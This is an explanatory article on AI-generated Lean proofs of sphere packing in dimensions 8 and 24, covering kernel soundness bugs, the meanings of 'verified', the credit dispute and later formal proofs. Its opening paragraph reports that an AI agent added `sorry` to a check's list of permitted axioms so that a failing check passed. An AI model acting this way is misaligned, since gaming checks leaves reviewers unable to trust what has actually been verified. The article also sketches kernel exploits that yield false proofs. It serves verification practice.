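In a long project, however, an AI agent may be able to edit the checks. On 20 May 2026, a theorem in the quantum complexity project temporarily relied on a lemma with a `sorry`, so the automatic axiom check failed. An AI agent then added `sorry` to the check's list of permitted axioms to make it pass. An audit detected the change 14 minutes later, and the project restored the list and completed the missing proof. Reviewers are therefore safer if they run the checks from a copy that the agent cannot change.

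*ProofVMM* (2026) summarizes four criteria from Buzzard for accepting an important Lean theorem: a trusted statement, a clean build, confirmation that the code proves exactly that statement, and a check by an independent kernel. If the maintainers' account is accurate, the eight-dimensional proof meets the first three, but it does not clearly meet the fourth because lean4checker uses Lean's own kernel. *The Equational Theories Project* (2025), a large collaboration on algebraic laws, also ran lean4lean, a separately written checker. For dimension 24, the published accounts document only a clean build without `sorry`.

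### Kernel bugs discovered in 2026

Checking proofs with a second kernel became more important in July 2026, when Lean's developers fixed two bugs that could make the Lean kernel accept false theorems. The version of the eight-dimensional code discussed in Hariharan's February thread used Lean 4.28.0, which predates both fixes.

Patrick Hulin found the first bug with the help of the AI model GPT-5.6 Sol. *Lean 4.32.1* (Lean Language Reference, 22 July 2026) explains that a malicious program could use the bug to obtain a proof of `False`, a statement from which every other statement follows. The program had to run in the same process as the kernel, where it already had simpler ways to cheat. Comparator was not vulnerable to this bug.

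The second bug was more serious. The forum user skybrian quotes the developers' account in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*. On 25 July, Ramana Kumar published a sorry-free "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, produced with AI assistance. The conjecture is that repeatedly halving even numbers and replacing any odd number n with 3n + 1 always leads to 1. The "disproof" exploited an error in how the kernel handled nested inductive types, which are data types whose definitions refer to themselves inside another type. Three days later, Kiran Gopinathan reduced it to a short proof of `False`, and the developers had a fix within an hour of his report.

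This bug also affected Comparator, as the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026) states. An independent checker called nanoda did not have this bug but had a different one, and Kumar showed that a single proof could exploit both bugs. Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-72844* lists every Lean version before 4.32.2 as affected. It adds that the resulting proof of `False` uses no axioms, so the axiom list would not reveal the problem. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.33.0* (2026), from 10 August, reports further fixes, including one for another bug that affected Comparator users.

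In September, Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) showed a nonsensical proof that Lean's editor marked as checked. This time the bug was outside the kernel, in a low-level function that extracts parts of a text string. The bug affected all stable versions of Lean up to 4.33.1.

These discoveries are a reason to recheck the sphere-packing proofs but not a strong reason to doubt them. The attacks on the kernel rely on code built to trigger the bugs. In the version Lutra Security describes, the attacker pads two expressions to get around the kernel's cache of earlier results. Gauss had a valid mathematical argument to follow, so it had much less need of such a trick than someone trying to settle the Collatz conjecture. Still, the Collatz case shows that work with AI can produce a false proof that the kernel accepts.

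A recheck would use a corrected Lean kernel and a current version of nanoda. Reservoir, Lean's package directory, lists nanoda as an additional kernel that Comparator can run. The Lean Kernel Arena tests such checkers on valid and invalid proofs, which helps reviewers choose a reliable one. Even with two kernels, the certificate would depend on a small *trusted base* of unchecked parts, including the consistency of Lean's logic, the software around the kernels and the computer itself. For the mathematics of sphere packing, a mistake in the final statement is probably a greater risk than any of these.

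### Four meanings of "verified"

Hariharan and colleagues call the eight-dimensional proof correct and explain in a footnote that this means verified by the Lean kernel. Popular accounts often use the word more broadly. Live Science's *AI just verified a proof*, for instance, describes Viazovska's arguments as translated into Lean and checked at every step. That description combines two claims, that the theorem is true and that the published argument is correct, which are supported by different evidence.

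The best-supported claim is that both theorems are true. In dimension 8, the evidence is a formal proof, definitions written by people, the maintainers' checks, and a published proof that specialists had already accepted. The evidence in dimension 24 is also strong, because specialists had accepted the published proof for that dimension too, but fewer checks on the Lean code are documented.

The kernel checked the proof that Gauss wrote, which does not establish whether the published argument is right. A theorem can be true even if one of its published proofs contains a mistake. In dimension 8, a formal proof that follows the blueprint uses Lee's proof of the inequalities, so it does not check Viazovska's interval arithmetic. It also does not correct the conflicting signs in her formulas for b. In dimension 24, Gauss started from the published paper, so its code may follow that paper's argument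 more closely.

The blueprint's argument is a third thing that could be verified. Hariharan and colleagues write that they set up the project to check this modified argument and not every part of Viazovska's original one. They are still comparing Gauss's code with the blueprint and may replace some parts with new proofs. The kernel's approval doesn't show that the code follows the blueprint, because a different valid proof would also pass. There was no blueprint for dimension 24.

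Finally, people may call a proof verified when they mean that someone understands it. Verification in this sense had hardly begun when the maintainers announced the eight-dimensional result. Three days later, Martin Dvořák pointed out in Hariharan's thread that the main theorem in the project's main branch still had `sorry` as its proof. Birkbeck directed him to Gauss's contribution, which the maintainers had kept separate. According to Hariharan's summary of a February meeting, they planned to review and adopt it in small pieces and never merge it whole. Renshaw hoped that the project's leaders would eventually explain the code to others, as chess experts had explained the games of the AI system AlphaZero.

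### Results that the theorems do not cover

The density theorems do not establish the uniqueness of E8 or the greatest number of balls that can touch a central one. Separate proofs established that number in 1979. Density is an average over large regions, so a few balls can crowd around one ball without affecting it.

*Universal optimality*, which Math, Inc. mentions among Viazovska's later work, is another separate result. For points that repel one another under a broad class of forces that weaken with distance, E8 and the Leech lattice have the lowest possible energy among arrangements with the same number of points per unit volume. When the force is very steep, the energy depends mainly on the closest points, so universal optimality implies that the two lattices are the densest packings. The density theorems do not imply universal optimality, because they do not cover gentler forces.

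Gauss's two theorems give the value of `SpherePackingConstant d` only for d = 8 and d = 24, although the constant is defined in every dimension and the linear programming bound is a general theorem. The two theorems do not help with dimension 4, for example, because the bound still needs a suitable auxiliary function there.

The Lean proof does not cover the three-dimensional case. Lean cannot simply import the Flyspeck proof, which is in HOL Light and Isabelle, so Morrison, in *Kepler conjecture (optimal sphere packing in ℝ³)*, poses the Kepler conjecture as a separate problem for Lean. The proposed statement defines density as a limit superior and allows any set of centres, so a solution would be directly comparable with the theorems in dimensions 8 and 24.

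## March to December 2026: credit, code repair and later formal proofs

Mathematicians argued about whether Math, Inc. should have finished other people's project without telling them, and about how valuable its code was, given that everyone already believed the theorems. Nobody disputed that Lean had accepted Gauss's proofs.

### The credit dispute

Hariharan told Scientific American that his team had put two years of work into the project, and then Math, Inc. solved it. The team had also planned to base a student's undergraduate thesis on part of the formalization. Hariharan sounded resigned, remarking that AI is disruptive. Poiroux said in the same article that he and his colleagues, in their excitement, had not fully considered the consequences. He said he understood why they might seem to have kept their progress secret on purpose, and promised more care in future.

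*Mathematicians in the Age of AI* (Avigad 2026) set out the team's case at greater length. Avigad supervises Hariharan's doctorate, so he is not neutral, but he also directs an institute that supports the use of AI in mathematics. By his account, the team had no objection to AI and had been accepting AI-written code, revising it to its own standards and merging it. Its objection, he says, was that Math, Inc. contributed openly in November 2025, then fell silent and used its computing resources to get a spectacular result. Avigad calls this "drive-by proving", a phrase he borrows from Matt Ballard.

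One worry was that the company's press release would present the result as a success for AI alone. That would have been unfair to the volunteers, most of them early in their careers, whose plans and definitions Gauss had used. Avigad thought the bigger danger was that the company would declare the project done. Because the correctness of Viazovska's theorem was never in doubt, he considered the formal proof on its own "close to worthless". The volunteers wanted to understand the mathematics better and build libraries for later work. If everyone thought the project was finished, they would get little credit for the slow work of making the code readable and reusable.

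Math, Inc. partly addressed both concerns. It announced the eight-dimensional result jointly with the maintainers, and it names the six people who wrote the blueprint and the earlier code. Avigad acknowledges that the company cooperated on credit and that it promised to revise the code openly with the team. In March he described the Lean community as cautiously optimistic.

The code was public, so the company was free to use it, and Hariharan and Viazovska had invited AI firms to take part only weeks before. But the volunteers kept working through January on steps that Gauss was about to complete. Messaging the team before the five-day run would have taken Math, Inc. little effort, and the team could then have asked it to leave the student's topic alone.

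By October the criticism was harsher. Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026), in *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, wrote that Math, Inc. had "tried to hijack" the project and that, apart from demonstrating the technology, it had "contributed nothing to mathematics". The word "hijack" is hard to reconcile with the joint announcement, or with Poiroux's co-authorship of the maintainers' own paper. Whether the result contributed nothing depends on what happened to the code.

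### Faults in the eight-dimensional code

Hariharan and colleagues consider proofs of several hundred lines and lemmas such as 4 = 2 + 2 undesirable in code that people have to maintain, even though the kernel accepts them. Long proofs take longer to compile, and when a new version of Mathlib breaks one step, someone has to find that step among hundreds of others. The project also has to maintain Gauss's special cases of Mathlib theorems, which are harder to reuse. A lemma about Gaussians of one width, for example, doesn't help someone who needs a different width.

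The maintainers complained about definitions because formalizers expect each one to come with an *API*, a set of lemmas that let people use it without looking inside. For the density of a packing, these lemmas would include that it never exceeds 1 and that it stays the same when the packing is scaled up. Most of the 161 definitions that Birkbeck's AI tool counted in Gauss's code had no such lemmas. In Hariharan's discussion thread, Buzzard pointed out that the only way to prove anything about such a definition is to replace the name with what it stands for. The name may help to organize the code, but it adds a step to every proof. Birkbeck replied that the extra steps may not be a problem for an AI system.

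He did find one definition with an API, and it had a different fault. A group of symmetries such as Γ(2) contains some shifts z → z + h, and the smallest positive h is the *width* of the group at infinity. It is 1 for the full group behind E₄ and E₆, and 2 for Γ(2), which is why the theta functions have series in √q. Gauss defined the width as follows:

```lean
noncomputable def cuspWidth : ℝ := (G Γ).strictWidthInfty
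```

Here Γ is a group of 2 × 2 matrices with whole-number entries and determinant 1. `G Γ` is the same group regarded as a group of real matrices, and `strictWidthInfty` is Mathlib's existing definition of the width. Gauss's `cuspWidth` is a new name for a special case of that definition. Gauss then proved three lemmas about it, two of which restate lemmas that Mathlib has for all groups of invertible real 2 × 2 matrices. Anyone who built on Gauss's version would have to start again to work with the other groups. Birkbeck thought it was still hard for these systems to prove more than the current goal requires.

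Hariharan and colleagues write that a person would often turn a repeated argument into a lemma, whereas Gauss often just repeated it. If a ten-line argument occurs five times, stating it once and citing it five times replaces 50 lines with about 15. Aryal measured how much of this possible saving formal proofs achieve. The figure was 31 per cent in a large collection of proofs by OpenAI's models and 73 per cent in Mathlib. Some of the gap comes from Lean's automatic proof-finding tools. Among proofs that call none of these tools, the figures were 55 and 86 per cent.

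Aryal also found that intermediate claims made 40 per cent of OpenAI's proofs longer, compared with 13 per cent of Mathlib's. These numbers describe OpenAI's models, not Gauss, but they suggest that the maintainers had encountered a common tendency of AI provers.

### The clean-up and its abandonment

Math, Inc. said in its announcement that a proof that compiles "is not the end of the story" and that organizing and maintaining formal proofs is harder. The company called Gauss's automatic refactoring of the code a first step and promised to keep working with the maintainers so that the code would remain usable.

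In the Lean community's history of the project, the maintainers first described the code as extremely impressive for its scale and sophistication, but not yet up to their repository's standards. They planned to work with Math, Inc. to shorten, reorganize and generalize it, and asked volunteers to join the weekly meetings. They already knew from Gauss's refactoring that this would be slow. Hariharan and colleagues concluded that the next challenge for autoformalization was to write reusable code.

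Avigad and colleagues report that the team soon found cleaning up Gauss's code more trouble than it was worth. The team discarded the code and is writing the eight-dimensional proof properly, still with a lot of help from AI. This version was still unfinished in mid-October. Gauss's sorry-free proof remains available as an archived contribution to the project and in Math, Inc.'s repository.

In January the maintainers had estimated that they needed six more months to finish dimension 8 with existing tools. Nearly nine months later they were still working. The comparison is a little unfair to Gauss, because the estimate covered only the proof, and the team now also wants a high-quality library. Even so, Gauss's run doesn't seem to have brought that library any closer, and trying to repair the code took up some of the volunteers' time.

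Avigad's worst fear did not come true, because the volunteers carried on after the announcement even though the theorem already had a formal proof. In *Verification, Formalisation and Canonisation*, a talk at the Tata Institute on 6 August, Hariharan (2026) discussed the project under the heading "Canonising a Verification". A project with less committed leaders might have stopped, but he and Viazovska had unusually strong reasons to continue, since she had found the original proof and he had written his master's thesis on formalizing it.

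Nobody has reported cleaning up or merging the 24-dimensional code, and the version Math, Inc. released is still the only one known. It extends Gauss's eight-dimensional code, which the maintainers have now discarded. Their new library will contain different lemmas under different names, so adding the 24-dimensional theorem to it will require adapting Gauss's proof or writing a new one. Experience in dimension 8 suggests that writing a new one may be easier. The existing proof can still be checked with the version of Lean that Gauss wrote it for.

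The maintainers had also promised a second post, about the technical work by people and by Gauss, and a longer paper once the project was complete. Neither seems to have appeared by early December. The paper would be the natural place to explain how Gauss's proof relates to the blueprint, but the team has less reason to study this now that the code has been discarded.

### Larger formal proofs

In March, Lichtman called the sphere-packing code the largest single Lean proof in history, though a larger one soon followed. The sphere-packing code was about 200,000 lines long, a tenth the size of Mathlib, which more than 600 people had built since 2017. Math, Inc. noted that the largest projects by human teams rarely exceed 500,000 lines.

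| Formal proof | Date in 2026 | Lines of Lean | Time reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sphere packing in dimensions 8 and 24 | February | About 200,000 | Five days and two weeks |
| Fermat's Last Theorem | September | 13.4 million | 11 days |
| Armstrong and Vicol on anomalous diffusion | September–October | 270,000 | About 36 hours |
| Caffarelli–Kohn–Nirenberg theorem on fluid flow | September–October | 414,000 | About 48 hours |

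Scott Armstrong, a mathematician in Paris, supplied the two entries with the shortest times. In *Autoformalization is now very easy*, Armstrong (2026) writes that in April he still did not expect to be formalizing his own papers by the end of the year. He and his collaborators then took two or three weeks to formalize several results, including his 145-page paper with Vicol. The formalization of that paper has about 1,900 lines per page, compared with roughly 7,000 for the 24-dimensional sphere-packing paper. The difference is partly because the sphere-packing paper is short and relies on a great deal of earlier work, which Gauss also had to formalize if it proved uniqueness.

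### Fermat's Last Theorem

The closest parallel to the sphere-packing dispute came in early September, when the AI company Anthropic completed a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which Buzzard was already formalizing. The theorem says that aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has no solutions in positive whole numbers if n is at least 3. Buzzard had a five-year grant to reduce it to results known in the 1980s. A team of Claude agents proved the whole theorem in eleven days. Anthropic reports that people occasionally commented on priorities or offered encouragement, but the only Lean they wrote was the one-line statement of the theorem.

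The run used about six billion tokens (word fragments), or roughly 450 for every line of finished code, so most of the output must have been reasoning or discarded attempts. Early attempts had failed because the agents lost track of their work and duplicated it. According to DAPLab (2026), a research group at Columbia University, a platform called Prove2Me solved this by keeping all statements and their dependencies in one shared structure, which an agent can search for an existing result before proving its own. Judging by its eight-dimensional code, Gauss would probably have benefited from something similar.

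The checks on the Fermat proof are better documented than those on the 24-dimensional one. Anthropic reports that the proof uses only Lean's three standard axioms and that its statement of the theorem matches Mathlib's. Buzzard compiled the code himself and ran Comparator on it. He writes in *FLT* (2026), a post on his blog Xena, that the code takes nearly 20 times as long to compile as Mathlib on a 96-core machine.

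Buzzard congratulated Anthropic, although he thought mathematicians learned essentially nothing about the theorem from the formal proof. He had already been 99.9 per cent sure that the theorem was true. He was impressed that AI could formalize thousands of pages of literature in eleven days, and he expects this to make refereeing papers less painful. He is continuing his own project, which aims to add the basic objects of modern number theory to Mathlib and to produce a document in which people can explore the proof.

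The circumstances help to explain why Buzzard reacted more warmly than the sphere-packing team. Anthropic emailed him before the announcement and gave him access to a computer large enough for the code. Claude's proof built partly on his project's code, but it formalized an argument from the 1990s, and Buzzard is working on a more modern one. His project therefore still had its own proof to formalize. Gauss, by contrast, had completed the sphere-packing team's own plan.

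Asher (2026), in *What did the Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem formalize?*, used AI agents to compare selected lemmas in the Fermat code with the papers behind them, and found faults similar to those in the sphere-packing code. Some lemmas covered only the special curves needed for Fermat's theorem, and others used different definitions. Asher found no mathematical error in the differences he investigated. The final theorem is secure, but the code may not contain the famous intermediate results in their general form.

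### The argument over formalizing everything

Lichtman has called for a Mathematics Autoformalization Project. Asher (2026) supports him in *Formalize everything, now!*, arguing that autoformalization now works at scale and that people should use it to build a formal library of all known mathematics. Investors have also become interested in the field. Axiom, one of the new companies, raised $200 million in March 2026.

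Avigad and colleagues like the idea of such a library but object to building it as quickly as possible. They cite the sphere-packing project, and then the Fermat proof, as examples of what can go wrong. They argue that when a theorem is not in doubt, a formal proof is valuable only if people can use it to do more mathematics. They consider a poor formalization of a known result worse than none, because a library that nobody uses would waste money and could discourage people from writing a better one.

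The history of the eight-dimensional proof supports half of this argument. Gauss's code was a poor foundation for a library, but it did not block a better version, because the team was able to throw it away and start again with better tools. Discarding a proof that takes five days to generate is no great loss. The lasting losses were the student's thesis topic and the months of attempted repairs, and both would grow if companies did the same to many projects at once.

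### New theorems with formal proofs

A formal proof matters more when the theorem is new. In October OpenAI announced solutions that blow up in finite time for the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow. Avigad and colleagues call the written proof mostly incomprehensible but have little doubt that the result is correct, because it came with a Lean formalization. Although the formal proof was clearly useful here, they are still unhappy with how OpenAI credited earlier ideas.

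OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* includes new upper bounds on sphere-packing density in high dimensions. An internal version of the model Astra found the arguments for all ten problems, which OpenAI says cost roughly $2,000, and then formalized each in Lean. Here an AI system produced both the theorem and its formal proof, whereas Gauss had formalized a proof that specialists had accepted ten years earlier.

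Avigad and colleagues also name two results they think AI companies handled well. One is OpenAI's work on the unit distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. The other is Anthropic's work on the density of the zeros of the Riemann zeta function, which is closely tied to the distribution of prime numbers. Both contributed to understanding, and other mathematicians have since built on them.

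On 4 December OpenAI released a disproof of the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, based on a space that matches the four-dimensional sphere continuously but not smoothly. GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026) distinguishes the Lean proof, which covers one such space, from the six accompanying papers, which argue that there are infinitely many. One example is enough to refute the conjecture, but readers who want the stronger result still have to check the papers.
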